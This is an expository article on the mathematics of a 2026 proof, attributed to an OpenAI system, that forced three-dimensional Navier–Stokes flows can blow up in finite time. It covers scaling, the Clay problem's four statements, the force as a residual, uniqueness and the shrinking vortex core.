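# The mathematics of OpenAI's 2026 proof of finite-time blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations

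## The Navier–Stokes equations and the prize question

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of viscous fluids such as water and air. Claude-Louis Navier formulated them in 1822 and George Stokes in 1845, and engineers and scientists now use them for aircraft design, weather forecasting and the study of blood flow. For about ninety years mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, with a prize of $1 million. The official statement of the problem is Charles Fefferman's *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (2022). In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that one of its systems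 had proved that the speed can become unbounded when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official statement treats the case without a force as a separate question.

### The equations term by term

There are two unknowns. The velocity u(x, t) is a vector with three components at each point x and time t, and the pressure p(x, t) is a single number. For a fluid of constant density, which we may take to be one, they satisfy

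∂ₜu + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,

∇·u = 0.

The first line is Newton's second law for a small parcel of fluid, and its first two terms add up to the parcel's acceleration. The term ∂ₜu is the rate at which the velocity changes at a fixed point. The term (u·∇)u, called advection, is the rate at which the parcel's velocity changes because the parcel moves to places where the velocity is different. For example, water speeds up as it enters the narrow part of a pipe, even if the flow at each fixed point never changes. Advection is quadratic in u, so doubling the velocity quadruples it, and most of the mathematical difficulty comes from this term.

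The Laplacian Δu, a sum of second derivatives in space, measures the difference between the average velocity near a point and the velocity at that point. The viscous term νΔu acts as internal friction, pulling the velocity of each parcel towards that of its neighbours. The positive constant ν, the viscosity, sets the strength of this friction. Friction smooths out a feature of width ℓ in a time of about ℓ²/ν, so it works fastest on the finest detail. This is the basic reason for hoping that viscosity might always prevent a singularity.

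Pressure pushes fluid from high values of p towards low ones. The second line, ∇·u = 0, means that the fluid is incompressible. As much fluid leaves any small region as enters it, so a squeeze in one direction forces a stretch in another. The equations contain no time derivative of p, but taking the divergence of the first line gives Δp = −∑ᵢⱼ ∂ᵢ∂ⱼ(uᵢuⱼ) + ∇·f. Tao (2011) explains in *Localisation and compactness properties of the Navier-Stokes global regularity problem* that the pressure at any moment then follows from the velocity and force over the whole of space at that moment, so a change in one place alters the pressure everywhere at once.

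The last term, f, is an external force per unit mass, such as gravity or, in an example from Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the push of a propeller. A flow is unforced if f = 0 and forced otherwise.

Setting ν = 0 removes friction and leaves the Euler equations, which Leonhard Euler published in 1757. For blow-up in the whole of space, the size of a positive viscosity does not matter, so the problem is the same for honey and water. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the manuscript that contains the proof, shows that if u solves the equations with viscosity one, then √ν u(x/√ν, t) solves them with viscosity ν, after matching changes to the pressure and the force. This rescaling cannot reach ν = 0, so the Euler equations need their own analysis.

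### Smoothness, energy and blow-up

A function is smooth if it has derivatives of every order. A smooth flow has no jumps, kinks or infinite values in the velocity or in any of its rates of change. The kinetic energy of the fluid is

E(t) = ½ ∫ |u(x, t)|² dx.

To see how it changes, take the dot product of the momentum equation with u and integrate over space. Advection and pressure drop out, because in an incompressible fluid they only move energy from place to place. What remains is

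dE/dt = −ν ∫ |∇u|² dx + ∫ f·u dx.

Without a force, the energy can only fall. A force can add energy by doing work on the fluid. Let ‖u‖ denote the square root of ∫|u|² dx. The identity implies that ‖u(t)‖ is at most ‖u(0)‖ plus the integral of ‖f‖ over time, so a force for which this integral is finite can add only a finite amount of energy.

Smooth initial data that decay at infinity always produce a smooth solution for some short time. The solution blows up, or forms a singularity, at a finite time T if it cannot continue smoothly past T. Fefferman notes that in a Navier–Stokes blow-up the velocity must become unbounded near T. In an Euler blow-up, the speed might stay finite while the velocity gradient becomes infinite.

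A fluid's speed can become unbounded while its energy stays bounded. A region of width ℓ moving at speed U has energy of about U²ℓ³. If U grows like 1/ℓ as the region shrinks, its energy is about ℓ, which goes to zero as the speed goes to infinity.

Carl Wilhelm Oseen had already shown that solutions exist for a short time. In *On the motion of a viscous liquid filling space* (1934), Leray showed that the energy stays bounded, but he could not deduce that the motion stays regular. He suspected that some motions become irregular, but wrote, "Unfortunately I have not succeeded in creating an example of such a singularity."

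He avoided the obstacle by weakening the definition of a solution. He multiplied the equations by a smooth test field that vanishes outside a bounded region of space and time, integrated, and moved the derivatives from u onto the test field by integrating by parts. The resulting identity makes sense even if u is too rough to differentiate. A weak solution is a velocity that satisfies this identity for every test field and is incompressible in the same averaged sense.

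To construct a weak solution, Leray first smoothed the advection term by replacing its carrying velocity with a locally averaged copy. The altered equation has smooth solutions for all time. He then let the width of the averaging shrink to zero and extracted a limit from these solutions, proving that every initial velocity of finite energy has at least one weak solution that lasts for all time. He called these "turbulent solutions" and showed that each is smooth except at a closed set of times of total length zero. *Leray's fundamental work on the Navier-Stokes equations* (Ożański and Pooley, 2017) presents the argument in modern notation.

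That exceptional set is empty when the flow starts sufficiently close to rest, but he could not determine whether it is always empty for large initial data. He also could not show that the weak solution is unique, and there is now considerable evidence that it is not. Notes from a 2026 lecture by Javier Gómez-Serrano, *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown*, describe two results. In 2022, Albritton, Brué and Colombo constructed two different weak solutions that start from rest under the same force. In 2025, Hou, Wang and Yang announced a computer-assisted proof of non-uniqueness without a force. Neither result shows that a smooth flow can break down.

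### Why bounded energy is not enough

The reason the question stayed open so long is visible in a short calculation. Suppose u and p solve the unforced equations. For any number λ > 0, define

u_λ(x, t) = λ u(λx, λ²t),  p_λ(x, t) = λ² p(λx, λ²t).

With λ = 10 this is a copy of the flow that is ten times smaller, moves ten times faster and goes through the same history in a hundredth of the time. Substituting it into the equations multiplies the time derivative by λ·λ², the advection term by λ·λ·λ, the viscous term by λ·λ² and the pressure gradient by λ²·λ. These factors all equal λ³, so the copy is also a solution. (If there is a force, it becomes λ³f(λx, λ²t).) Under this scaling, neither advection nor viscosity becomes stronger relative to the other as the flow shrinks.

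The energy does change. Substituting y = λx,

∫ |λu(λx)|² dx = λ² · λ⁻³ ∫ |u(y)|² dy = λ⁻¹ ∫ |u(y)|² dy.

A copy a thousand times smaller has speeds a thousand times greater but only a thousandth of the energy. Conversely, if we know only that the energy is at most E₀ and we magnify a feature of width 1/λ to unit size, the bound on the magnified flow's energy is λE₀, which becomes useless as λ grows. Mathematicians call a quantity supercritical when its bound weakens at small scales in this way. The energy lost to friction, ν∫∫|∇u|² dx dt, is also supercritical. In a copy λ times smaller, the squared gradient contributes a factor of λ⁴ and the integration over space and time a factor of λ⁻⁵, so this quantity also scales as λ⁻¹.

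By contrast, ∫|u|³ dx does not change under the scaling, so a bound on it would be equally strong at every magnification. All known conditions that rule out a singularity require bounds that scale at least this well, whereas the bounds available for general flows scale only as well as the energy. Grujić calls this difference a "scaling gap".

Another way to see the problem is to compare two times. An energy E allows speeds of up to about E^(1/2) ℓ^(−3/2) in a region of width ℓ. Fluid at that speed crosses the region in a time proportional to ℓ^(5/2), while friction needs a time proportional to ℓ² to act. When ℓ is small, the crossing time is much shorter, so the energy bound does not rule out energy moving to ever smaller scales before friction has had time to act. *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation* (Tao, 2014) uses this principle to construct a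 singularity for an altered version of the equations, which shows that energy and the standard estimates cannot prove smoothness without finer information about the advection term.

The same arithmetic explains which neighbouring problems are tractable. If we replace the friction −Δ by a stronger version (−Δ)^α, friction acts in a time proportional to ℓ^(2α), which matches the crossing time when α = 5/4. Solutions are known to stay smooth for all time when α ≥ 5/4, but real viscosity has α = 1. In two dimensions, the energy of a region is about U²ℓ², so the crossing time is proportional to ℓ², as is the time in which ordinary viscosity acts. Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved decades ago that two-dimensional flows stay smooth.

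Two-dimensional flow also lacks vortex stretching, which matters a great deal in three dimensions. The vorticity ω = ∇×u measures the local spin of the fluid. In two dimensions, an unforced flow only carries vorticity along and diffuses it. In three dimensions, the equation for ω has an extra term, (ω·∇)u, which describes the stretching. When a spinning column of fluid is pulled lengthwise, it becomes thinner and spins faster.

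Supercriticality removes the obvious argument against a singularity but does not prove that one occurs. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) uses the scaling to shrink OpenAI's forced flow and insert it near any given smooth solution. If the extra force this requires is measured by its square-integrated size, including s derivatives, added up over time, then its size is about λ^(s − 1/2), which tends to zero as λ grows precisely when s < 1/2. The paper's theorem has the same threshold: for fluid starting from rest, there are forces that cause blow-up by a prescribed time arbitrarily close to every smooth force, measured this way, exactly when s < 1/2.

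### The four alternatives

Fefferman asks for a proof of any one of four statements, labelled (A) to (D), all for three dimensions and positive viscosity. Two are set in all of space, R³, and two in a periodic box, R³/Z³, where the flow repeats with period one in each direction. Neither setting has walls. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that without a boundary "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff", whereas a singularity in a model with walls may be caused by the walls.

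| Statement | Setting | Force | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Whole space | f = 0 | Every admissible initial velocity has an acceptable solution for all t ≥ 0 |
| (B) | Periodic box | f = 0 | Every admissible initial velocity has an acceptable solution for all t ≥ 0 |
| (C) | Whole space | Any admissible f | For some admissible initial velocity and force, no acceptable solution exists for all t ≥ 0 |
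| (D) | Periodic box | Any admissible f | For some admissible initial velocity and force, no acceptable solution exists for all t ≥ 0 |

The words "admissible" and "acceptable" stand for precise conditions. In the whole of space, the initial velocity u₀ must be smooth and divergence-free, and it must die away at large distances, together with all its derivatives, faster than any power of the distance:

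|∂ₓ^α u₀(x)| ≤ C_{αK} (1 + |x|)^(−K) for every α and K.

The force must be smooth and satisfy the corresponding condition in space and time:

|∂ₓ^α ∂ₜ^m f(x, t)| ≤ C_{αmK} (1 + |x| + t)^(−K) for every α, m and K.

Here α and m specify the derivatives, and the constants C may depend on α, m and K. In an acceptable solution, u and p must be smooth at all points and all times t ≥ 0, and there must be a single constant C such that ∫|u(x, t)|² dx < C for all t ≥ 0.

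In the periodic box, u₀ must be smooth, divergence-free and periodic. The force must be smooth and periodic, and all its derivatives must decay in time faster than any power of t. A solution is acceptable if it is periodic and smooth for all t ≥ 0, with no separate energy condition.

The conditions on the solution exclude trivial singularities. For example, suppose the whole fluid moves in the x₁ direction at speed a(t) = 1/(1 − t), with pressure p = −a′(t)x₁. This flow satisfies the unforced equations, and its speed becomes infinite at t = 1. The pressure gradient is the same everywhere, so it accelerates all the fluid equally and no part moves relative to another. In the whole of space, the energy condition excludes this flow because its energy is infinite. In the periodic box, the velocity is periodic but the pressure is not, so only a condition on the pressure excludes the flow.

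Fefferman's original text did not require the pressure to be periodic, and an erratum now adds the requirement. Tao showed that if the pressure is allowed to slope, the force can be eliminated by passing to an accelerating frame of reference, so smoothness for all periodic forced flows is equivalent to smoothness for the unforced ones. A proof of (D) would therefore also have disproved (B) under the original wording, an implication that the erratum removes.

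A proof of any of the four statements counts as an answer. Under its *Millennium Prize Rules*, the Clay Mathematics Institute judges a solution against the official description, and for Navier–Stokes the rules allow a resolution in either direction. (A) and (C) could both be true, because (C) allows a nonzero force and (A) does not. Zero is also an admissible force in (C), so an unforced blow-up from admissible data in the whole of space would prove (C) and refute (A). A blow-up that depends on a nonzero force proves (C) but leaves (A) open. The same holds for the periodic pair, (B) and (D). OpenAI's theorem establishes (C) and (D) with a nonzero force.

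## What was proved, and what the external force does

The main theorem of the manuscript that OpenAI released on 8 September 2026 covers every positive viscosity. For each ν > 0 there are a force f, a closed and bounded region K of space, and a velocity u and pressure p, smooth at all times 0 ≤ t < 1, such that

∂ₜu + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f,  ∇·u = 0,  u(·, 0) = 0.

The force belongs to C_c^∞(R³ × (0, ∞)), u and p vanish outside K at every time before t = 1, and

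sup_{0≤t<1} ‖u(t)‖_{L²} < ∞,  lim sup_{t↑1} ‖u(t)‖_{L^∞} = ∞.

Consequently, no smooth solution with the same force and the same initial velocity exists for all t ≥ 0 with bounded energy.

The force in this statement depends on the viscosity, so the same force need not work for all fluids. The notation C_c^∞ means that f is smooth and vanishes outside a bounded region of space and a bounded time interval that begins after t = 0. OpenAI's force vanishes outside K and after t = 2. Statement (C) of the prize problem requires a force at all times t ≥ 0, so f must continue past the singularity, and it must be as smooth at t = 1 as at any other time. Any such force meets Fefferman's decay condition.

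The fluid starts at rest and, in this construction, stays at rest until some time after t = 1/2. All of its energy therefore comes from the force. The L² norm is the quantity ‖u‖ from the energy identity, and it stays bounded because the time integral of ‖f‖ is finite for every smooth force of compact support. Cao and colleagues also keep the friction term, which gives

‖u(t)‖² + 2ν ∫₀ᵗ ‖∇u(s)‖² ds ≤ (∫₀ᵗ ‖f(s)‖ ds)²,

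so friction dissipates only a finite amount of energy before the singularity.

The L^∞ norm is the largest speed anywhere in the fluid. An infinite lim sup means only that this speed exceeds every bound at some times arbitrarily close to t = 1, so it could still drop in between. In the constructed flow, the largest speed tends to infinity. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026), an independent account of the second half of the proof, gives a lower bound at every late time. The largest speed is at least a constant times τ^(−1/2−h), where τ = 1 − t is the time remaining and h is a small fixed exponent between 0 and 1/100. OpenAI's manuscript also locates this growth on a circle around the vertical axis whose radius is proportional to √τ. As τ falls from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶, the circle's radius shrinks by a factor of 100 and the speed of the fluid on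 it grows by a factor of slightly more than 100.

The velocity becomes infinite only at the origin. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) point out in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* that the velocity and all its derivatives have finite limits at t = 1 everywhere else.

### The force as a residual

The proof does not start from a force and solve for the flow. It starts from the flow. For any incompressible velocity u and any pressure p, define the residual

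R(u, p) = ∂ₜu + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

and set f = R(u, p). The momentum equation then holds by definition. With no restriction on f, blow-up is therefore trivial, since we can write down any velocity that becomes infinite at t = 1 and call whatever is left over the force. The difficulty is to find a blowing-up flow whose residual, with all its derivatives, stays finite and continuous through t = 1.

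An example shows how the trivial approach fails. Zhang (2024), in *A blow up solution of the Navier-Stokes equations with a critical force*, considers the velocity

v(x, t) = L φ(x/√τ), with L = ln(1/τ),

where φ is any smooth incompressible field that vanishes outside a bounded region. Let φ be a swirl around the vertical axis, and take ν = 1. As τ → 0 the swirl shrinks like √τ while its top speed grows like L. Its energy is proportional to L²τ^(3/2), which tends to zero. So far this looks like a good candidate. Now compute the azimuthal component of the residual, the one that pushes fluid around the axis. With y = x/√τ it is

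f_θ = τ⁻¹ [φ + L(½ y·∇φ − Δφ)]_θ.

For any swirl of bounded extent, the expression multiplying L is nonzero somewhere, so the force grows like L/τ, much faster than the velocity. At τ = 10⁻⁶ the speed is only about 14 times the top speed of φ, while the force is on the order of 14 million. Zhang calls this way of producing singularities "almost effortless" and the resulting force nonphysical.

Changing φ or the growth rate would not help. In a pure swirl the fluid only circles the axis, at a speed that depends on r, z and t. Advection then acts only in the radial direction, and the pressure has no net effect around a circle, so only friction and the external force can change the azimuthal velocity. Friction cannot raise its maximum, so the top speed after a time t is at most t times the largest azimuthal force applied so far. The speed therefore cannot become infinite in finite time unless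 the force does too. OpenAI contrasts its result with this case in its announcement, using the phrase "putting in an infinite force by hand".

In OpenAI's flow, the fluid also moves towards the axis and along it, so advection can carry momentum into the region of fast flow. The individual terms of the equation still diverge there. In the azimuthal direction, the acceleration, the transport of momentum and the friction each grow like τ^(−3/2−h), which is more than a billion at τ = 10⁻⁶, ignoring constant factors. But their sum tends to zero near the singular point faster than any power of τ. The force and all its derivatives are zero where and when the velocity becomes infinite.

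The force's largest effect is to set the fluid moving. OpenAI first constructs the flow near the singular point, then multiplies it by cutoff functions, which equal one near that point and fall smoothly to zero farther away. The cutoffs act on a vector potential whose curl gives the velocity, so the fluid stays incompressible. The time cutoff rises from zero to one well before t = 1, and during that rise the force brings the fluid from rest to the speeds of the constructed flow. Near the edge of K, the force keeps the motion from spreading outwards. Close to the singular point, only a tiny force remains. Part of it starts small waves, which then grow by drawing energy from the surrounding flow.

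A bounded force acting alone could give a parcel of fluid only a bounded speed in a finite time, so the rest of the acceleration has to come from the pressure and friction of the surrounding fluid. Constantin and colleagues prove that, in this particular construction, the external force, though small, still cannot vanish identically near the singular point.

The force can also be weak in total, as Cao and colleagues' shrunken copies show. In a copy ten times smaller, the peak force is a thousand times larger, but the force acts for a hundredth of the time in a thousandth of the volume, so the time integral of ‖f‖ falls by a factor of √10.

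Computing the force from the desired solution is legitimate, because (C) only requires that a suitable force exist. Once computed, f is a fixed function of position and time like any other.

### Why no smooth solution can exist

Proving (C) requires showing both that one flow becomes singular and that no other flow of the same fluid, starting from rest under the same force, stays smooth forever. OpenAI's manuscript proves the second part with a uniqueness argument.

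Suppose v is a smooth solution of bounded energy with the same force and zero initial velocity. Let w = v − u be the difference from the constructed flow, and π the difference of the pressures. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the force:

∂ₜw + (v·∇)w + (w·∇)u = νΔw − ∇π.

Take the dot product with w and integrate over space. If nothing comes in from infinity, the terms with v and π drop out because both flows are incompressible, and

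½ d/dt ‖w‖² + ν‖∇w‖² = −∫ w·(w·∇)u dx ≤ max|∇u| ‖w‖².

On any interval [0, T] with T < 1, the gradient of u is bounded, so by the inequality ‖w‖² grows at most exponentially. Since it starts at zero, w = 0 and the two flows coincide up to time T. This holds for every T < 1, so they coincide at all times before the singularity. But a smooth v must be bounded near the origin around t = 1, and u is not, so v cannot exist.

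Most of the work is in showing that nothing comes in from infinity. The prize problem requires only that v be smooth and have bounded energy. Its derivatives and pressure might still grow at large distances, and then integration by parts over all of space would not be justified. The proof therefore integrates over a ball of radius R with a smooth edge. It first shows that bounded energy determines the pressure gradient, which rules out a sloping pressure that accelerates the whole fluid at once. It then bounds every contribution from the edge by the dissipation inside the ball plus a constant divided by R. Letting R → ∞ removes the edge terms.

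The argument rules out only smooth solutions. Leray-type weak solutions still exist for all time under any admissible force, as Fefferman notes in the official problem statement. He also describes a theorem of Caffarelli, Kohn and Nirenberg that limits the size of the singular set of a suitable weak solution. For instance, the set cannot contain a curve traced by a moving point. The theorem allows an isolated singularity like the one here.

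### Other viscosities and the periodic box

The construction itself uses ν = 1. The rescaling to other viscosities stretches space and leaves time alone. With the matching pressure and force, it is

u_ν(x, t) = √ν u(x/√ν, t),  p_ν(x, t) = ν p(x/√ν, t),  f_ν(x, t) = √ν f(x/√ν, t).

Each derivative in space contributes a factor of 1/√ν. The advection term has two factors of √ν from the velocities and one factor of 1/√ν from the gradient, which leaves √ν. The viscous term has ν from the new viscosity, √ν from the velocity and 1/ν from the two derivatives, which also leaves √ν. The time derivative and the pressure gradient scale by √ν too, so the equation holds with force f_ν. The singularity still occurs at t = 1.

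The energy changes by a factor of ν^(5/2). For a viscosity of 1/100, the flow fills a region a tenth as wide, moves at a tenth of the speed and has 1/100,000 of the energy.

The result for the periodic box follows almost entirely from compact support. OpenAI shrinks the flow using the scaling of the unforced equations until K fits inside a cube of side one, and delays its start so that the blow-up still happens at t = 1. It then places an identical copy in every cube of the periodic lattice. At most one copy is moving at each point, so products between different copies vanish in the quadratic advection term, and the sum solves the equation exactly.

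In this construction the pressure also vanishes outside K, so the copies do not influence each other through it. This is possible because the force need not be divergence-free, so the term ∇·f in the pressure equation can cancel the pressure that the motion would otherwise create at a distance. The pressure is also periodic, as the erratum to the problem statement requires. Uniqueness is easier to prove in the periodic box because nothing can enter from infinity.

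### What follows for the four statements

The theorem establishes (C), and its periodic version establishes (D). Fefferman's wording requires the force to be zero only in (A) and (B), which leaves little doubt that a singularity under an applied force fits the Clay Institute's formulation. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned this after the manuscript appeared. Fefferman writes that he offered four statements to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping the heart of the problem.

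The theorem does not refute (A) or (B), since a fluid that starts at rest stays at rest if no force acts on it. If the force were switched off shortly before t = 1, the velocity at that moment would be an admissible initial velocity for (A), because it is smooth and vanishes outside K. But the fluid would then move differently from the constructed solution, and the theorem does not show whether it would develop a singularity.

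The theorem restricts how anyone could prove (A). If every step of a proof also worked with a smooth, compactly supported force, the proof would contradict the theorem. Any proof of (A) must therefore use the fact that the force is zero, or some property of the zero force that a general smooth force lacks.

### The stages of the proof

The manuscript is about 165 pages long, and a computer has checked the proof in the language Lean. It has four main stages.

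1. OpenAI constructs an axisymmetric background flow. A shrinking vortex, the core, joins an outer flow that only rotates, the exterior, across a ring-shaped region called the annulus. The background blows up at the required rate, but its residual diverges in the annulus, where the flow lacks some of the outward or inward transport of momentum that it needs. This missing transport is the stress.
2. Into the annulus go localised waves, called pulses. The shear of the background amplifies each pulse, and viscosity later damps it.
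3. The strengths of two families of pulses are then adjusted until their average transport of momentum equals the stress. Pulses can supply only certain stresses, so the first stage has to produce a background whose stress is one of them.
4. Repeated corrections reduce the error that remains. Their infinite sum leaves a residual that vanishes at the singular point faster than any power of the distance to it. The cutoffs then confine the flow to K, and an extension of the residual past t = 1 completes the force.

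Lei and Ren, at Fudan University, have rewritten the argument for human readers. Their first paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026), covers the background, and Part II covers the pulses and corrections. They claim no original mathematics, but they change some steps. Part I has a new linear model of the inner core. In Part II, the first set of pulses matches the complete stress of the background, whereas in OpenAI's proof it matches only the leading part and later corrections handle the difference.

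## The shrinking vortex at the centre of the flow

The speed becomes infinite in the core, a small region around the vertical axis that shrinks to the origin as t approaches 1. To leading order, the flow there is axisymmetric, and its pattern stays the same as it shrinks and speeds up.

### How the fluid moves

In the middle of the core, fluid spirals in towards the axis and then flows out along it, upwards above a dividing layer near z = 0 and downwards below it.

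The inward motion speeds up the rotation. A parcel's angular momentum per unit mass is r u_θ, which stays constant unless a torque acts on the parcel. If the parcel halves its distance from the axis, its azimuthal speed therefore doubles. In the core, friction carries some of the angular momentum back outwards, so the rotation strengthens more slowly than it would without friction.

Fluid moving in a circle needs a force of u_θ²/r per unit mass towards the centre. Pressure supplies this force because it is lower near the axis than farther out. The incoming fluid is incompressible, so it cannot pile up at the axis. It flows out along the axis, which makes room for more fluid to flow in.

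Close to the origin the motion is simple. Apart from a small upward drift, the profile that OpenAI chose gives

u_z ≈ 4z/τ,  u_r ≈ −2r/τ.

The distance between the axis and a parcel moving at these velocities is proportional to τ². When the time remaining falls by a factor of 10, the parcel comes 100 times closer to the axis, while the radius of the core shrinks by a factor of only about 3. So fluid enters the core from the sides and leaves it lengthwise. Fluid must leave because it is incompressible and the volume of the core shrinks to zero.

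Near the axis, the pressure is lowest at the middle plane z = 0, so the pressure force points towards that plane. The fluid nevertheless accelerates away from it. The formula for u_z gives an acceleration on the axis of 4z/τ² + 16z/τ² = 20z/τ², where the first term comes from the change over time and the second from advection. Friction must provide this push, because it is the only other force. The fluid slightly farther from the axis moves away from the plane faster and drags the fluid on the axis along with it.

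### How fast it shrinks and speeds up

With viscosity one, friction acts across a distance of about √τ in a time τ. The core's radius shrinks at this rate, so friction across the core remains as important as the flow itself right up to the singularity. The height shrinks slightly more slowly. Up to constant factors, the scales are

radius ≈ τ^(1/2),  height ≈ τ^(1/2−h),

|u_θ| and |u_z| ≈ τ^(−1/2−h),  |u_r| at most about τ^(−1/2).

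Dividing the height by the axial speed gives τ, so fluid can travel the length of the core in roughly the time that remains. Because the fluid is incompressible, the rate at which it converges on the axis, u_r divided by the radius, has to match the rate at which it spreads out along the axis, u_z divided by the height, so both are about 1/τ.

If h were zero, lengths would shrink like √τ and speeds would grow like 1/√τ, as in the scaling that turns one unforced solution into another. Mathematicians call blow-up at that rate Type I. Lei and Ren point out that the speed in the core grows faster than this, because √τ times the speed tends to infinity like τ^(−h).

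The small exponent also simplifies the equations. Friction along the axis is weaker than friction across it by a factor of τ^(2h), which tends to zero. In the radial direction, the pressure gradient and the term u_θ²/r are both of size τ^(−3/2−2h), while all other terms are at most of size τ^(−3/2). The equations for the leading flow therefore omit friction along the axis and balance the pressure gradient exactly against u_θ²/r. Later corrections, in powers of τ^(2h) at fixed scaled position, account for the omitted terms.

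Because the vortex grows faster than Type I, the angular momentum r u_θ at the edge of the core also tends to infinity, since it is about τ^(1/2) · τ^(−1/2−h) = τ^(−h). This cannot happen in an exactly axisymmetric flow that starts from rest under a smooth force of compact support. The argument that limits a pure swirl applies again, now to r u_θ. Advection only moves r u_θ around, so only the external force can raise its maximum, and in a finite time only by a finite amount. The growth therefore requires motions that vary with the angle around the axis, which in OpenAI's construction are the waves in the annulus.

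### Coordinates that shrink with the flow

A flow that keeps its shape while it shrinks is easiest to describe in coordinates that shrink with it. OpenAI uses a concentration scale q, a scaled height η and a scaled squared radius X, which satisfy

τ = q(1 − η²),  z = q^(1/2−h) η,  X = r²/(2q),

with q > 0 and −1 < η < 1. Eliminating η gives

q − z² q^(2h) = τ,

and for each height and each time before the singularity this equation has exactly one solution with η in the allowed range. If h were zero, the solution would be q = τ + z², with η = z/√(τ + z²). The true h is so small that this is a good guide. Near the middle plane q is about τ, and at heights much greater than √τ it is about z². So q is small only when both the time remaining and the height are small.

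Measuring everything in terms of q keeps the scaled height η finite at the singular time t = 1, whereas with τ it would go to infinity for every fixed z other than zero. At that time, η = 1 above the middle plane and η = −1 below it, and q stays positive in both regions. The leading velocity on the axis is then close to 4/z, which is finite everywhere except at the origin.

In these coordinates three fixed functions, called profiles, describe the rotation, the axial flow and the pressure:

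u_θ = q^(−1/2−h) E(X, η),

u_z = q^(−1/2−h) U(X, η),

p = q^(−1−2h) Π(X, η).

All the growth comes from the powers of q. The rotation profile E is zero on the axis and positive everywhere else, so the fluid circles in the same direction at every height.

Only E and U are free choices. The balance between pressure and rotation is ∂p/∂r = u_θ²/r. If we measure pressure relative to its value far from the axis, this gives

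Π(X, η) = −∫ E(x, η)²/(2x) dx, integrated from x = X to infinity.

The pressure is therefore negative everywhere, and at each height it is lowest on the axis. The radial velocity follows from U, because the fluid is incompressible and the radial velocity must vanish on the axis. On the axis itself OpenAI sets U equal to 4η plus a small constant. Neglecting that constant and h, incompressibility gives, close to the axis,

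r u_r ≈ −4X(1 − 2η²).

The fluid moves inwards where |η| is less than about 0.71, or roughly where |z| < √τ. Above and below that range it moves outwards. The description of fluid spiralling in and escaping along the axis therefore applies only to the central part of the core.

### Why the flow is slightly lopsided

On the axis, U = 4η + j₀, where j₀ is a small constant, included deliberately, that is positive and at most 0.05. Fluid at the exact middle therefore drifts upwards, and the axial velocity changes sign slightly below the middle plane, at η = −j₀/4. If j₀ were 0, the flow on the axis above z = 0 would mirror the flow below it.

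Symmetry causes trouble in the annulus, where the waves have to draw energy from the shear, the difference in velocity between neighbouring layers of fluid. They can draw it from a steep fall in angular velocity with distance from the axis or from a change in axial velocity with that distance. Away from the middle plane, the axial flow maintains the steep fall in angular velocity by carrying in angular momentum from layers that rotate faster. In an exactly symmetric flow, the fluid on the middle plane has no axial velocity at any radius. The waves there lose both sources of energy, because the fluid has no axial shear and receives no angular momentum from other layers to maintain the fall in angular velocity.

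The upward drift puts the two failures at different heights. A parcel on the axis keeps the same scaled height only at about η = −j₀/4.5, where the axial flow brings in nothing from other layers. This layer lies below the middle plane, so the pressure force on it points upwards. Friction has to balance most of that force, and it can do so only if the axial velocity changes with distance from the axis. The axial shear is therefore present where the rotation alone is too weak to feed the waves. If j₀ were zero, the layer would lie on the middle plane, where the pressure force vanishes and no such shear arises.

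Duraiswami (2026), in *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls*, computed approximate versions of the core and ran into another obstacle to symmetry. Far from the axis the flow is supposed to be pure rotation that needs no force. For this to hold, the leading flow must satisfy several conditions, including

∫ (u_z² + p) r dr = 0 at every height,

where the integral runs from the axis to infinity. It adds up the axial momentum that crosses a horizontal plane, including the effect of pressure. In a symmetric flow u_z is zero on the middle plane, and since p is negative everywhere, the integral cannot be zero.

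This argument applies to the core and annulus together. It requires axial motion somewhere on the middle plane but does not determine where, and Duraiswami also found a flow that meets the condition with a symmetric core and an asymmetric annulus. In his closest numerical match without a symmetric core, fluid passes along the axis in only one direction, whereas fluid flows out of OpenAI's core in both directions, with a slight upward bias.

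### Energy and dissipation

The energy of the core is roughly its volume times the square of its speed. The volume is about the radius squared times the height:

τ · τ^(1/2−h) = τ^(3/2−h).

The squared speed is τ^(−1−2h), so the energy is about

τ^(3/2−h) · τ^(−1−2h) = τ^(1/2−3h).

This tends to zero whenever h is less than 1/6, and OpenAI's h is below 1/100.

For the energy lost to friction we need the velocity gradient. The velocity changes by an amount comparable to itself across the radius of the core, so the gradient is about τ^(−1/2−h)/τ^(1/2) = τ^(−1−h). Squaring it and multiplying by the volume gives the dissipation rate,

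τ^(3/2−h) · τ^(−2−2h) = τ^(−1/2−3h).

The rate tends to infinity, but the total does not. From the moment when a time τ₀ remains, the core dissipates about

∫ τ^(−1/2−3h) dτ = τ₀^(1/2−3h) / (1/2 − 3h),

integrating from 0 to τ₀. This is finite, and it shrinks to zero with τ₀. Duraiswami calls the blow-up "energetically free" for this reason. These estimates cover only the core, but the energy identity already bounds both quantities for the complete flow, waves included.

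### A numerical example

With h = 0.005 and all constant factors set to 1, the scaling laws give the following values when 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹² time units remain.

| Quantity | Scaling | τ = 10⁻⁶ | τ = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | τ^(1/2) | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Height | τ^(1/2−h) | 1.07 × 10⁻³ | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Azimuthal and axial speed | τ^(−1/2−h) | 1,070 | 1.15 million |
| Radial speed, at most | τ^(−1/2) | 1,000 | 1 million |
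| Energy | τ^(1/2−3h) | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Dissipation rate | τ^(−1/2−3h) | 1,230 | 1.5 million |
| Height divided by radius | τ^(−h) | 1.07 | 1.15 |

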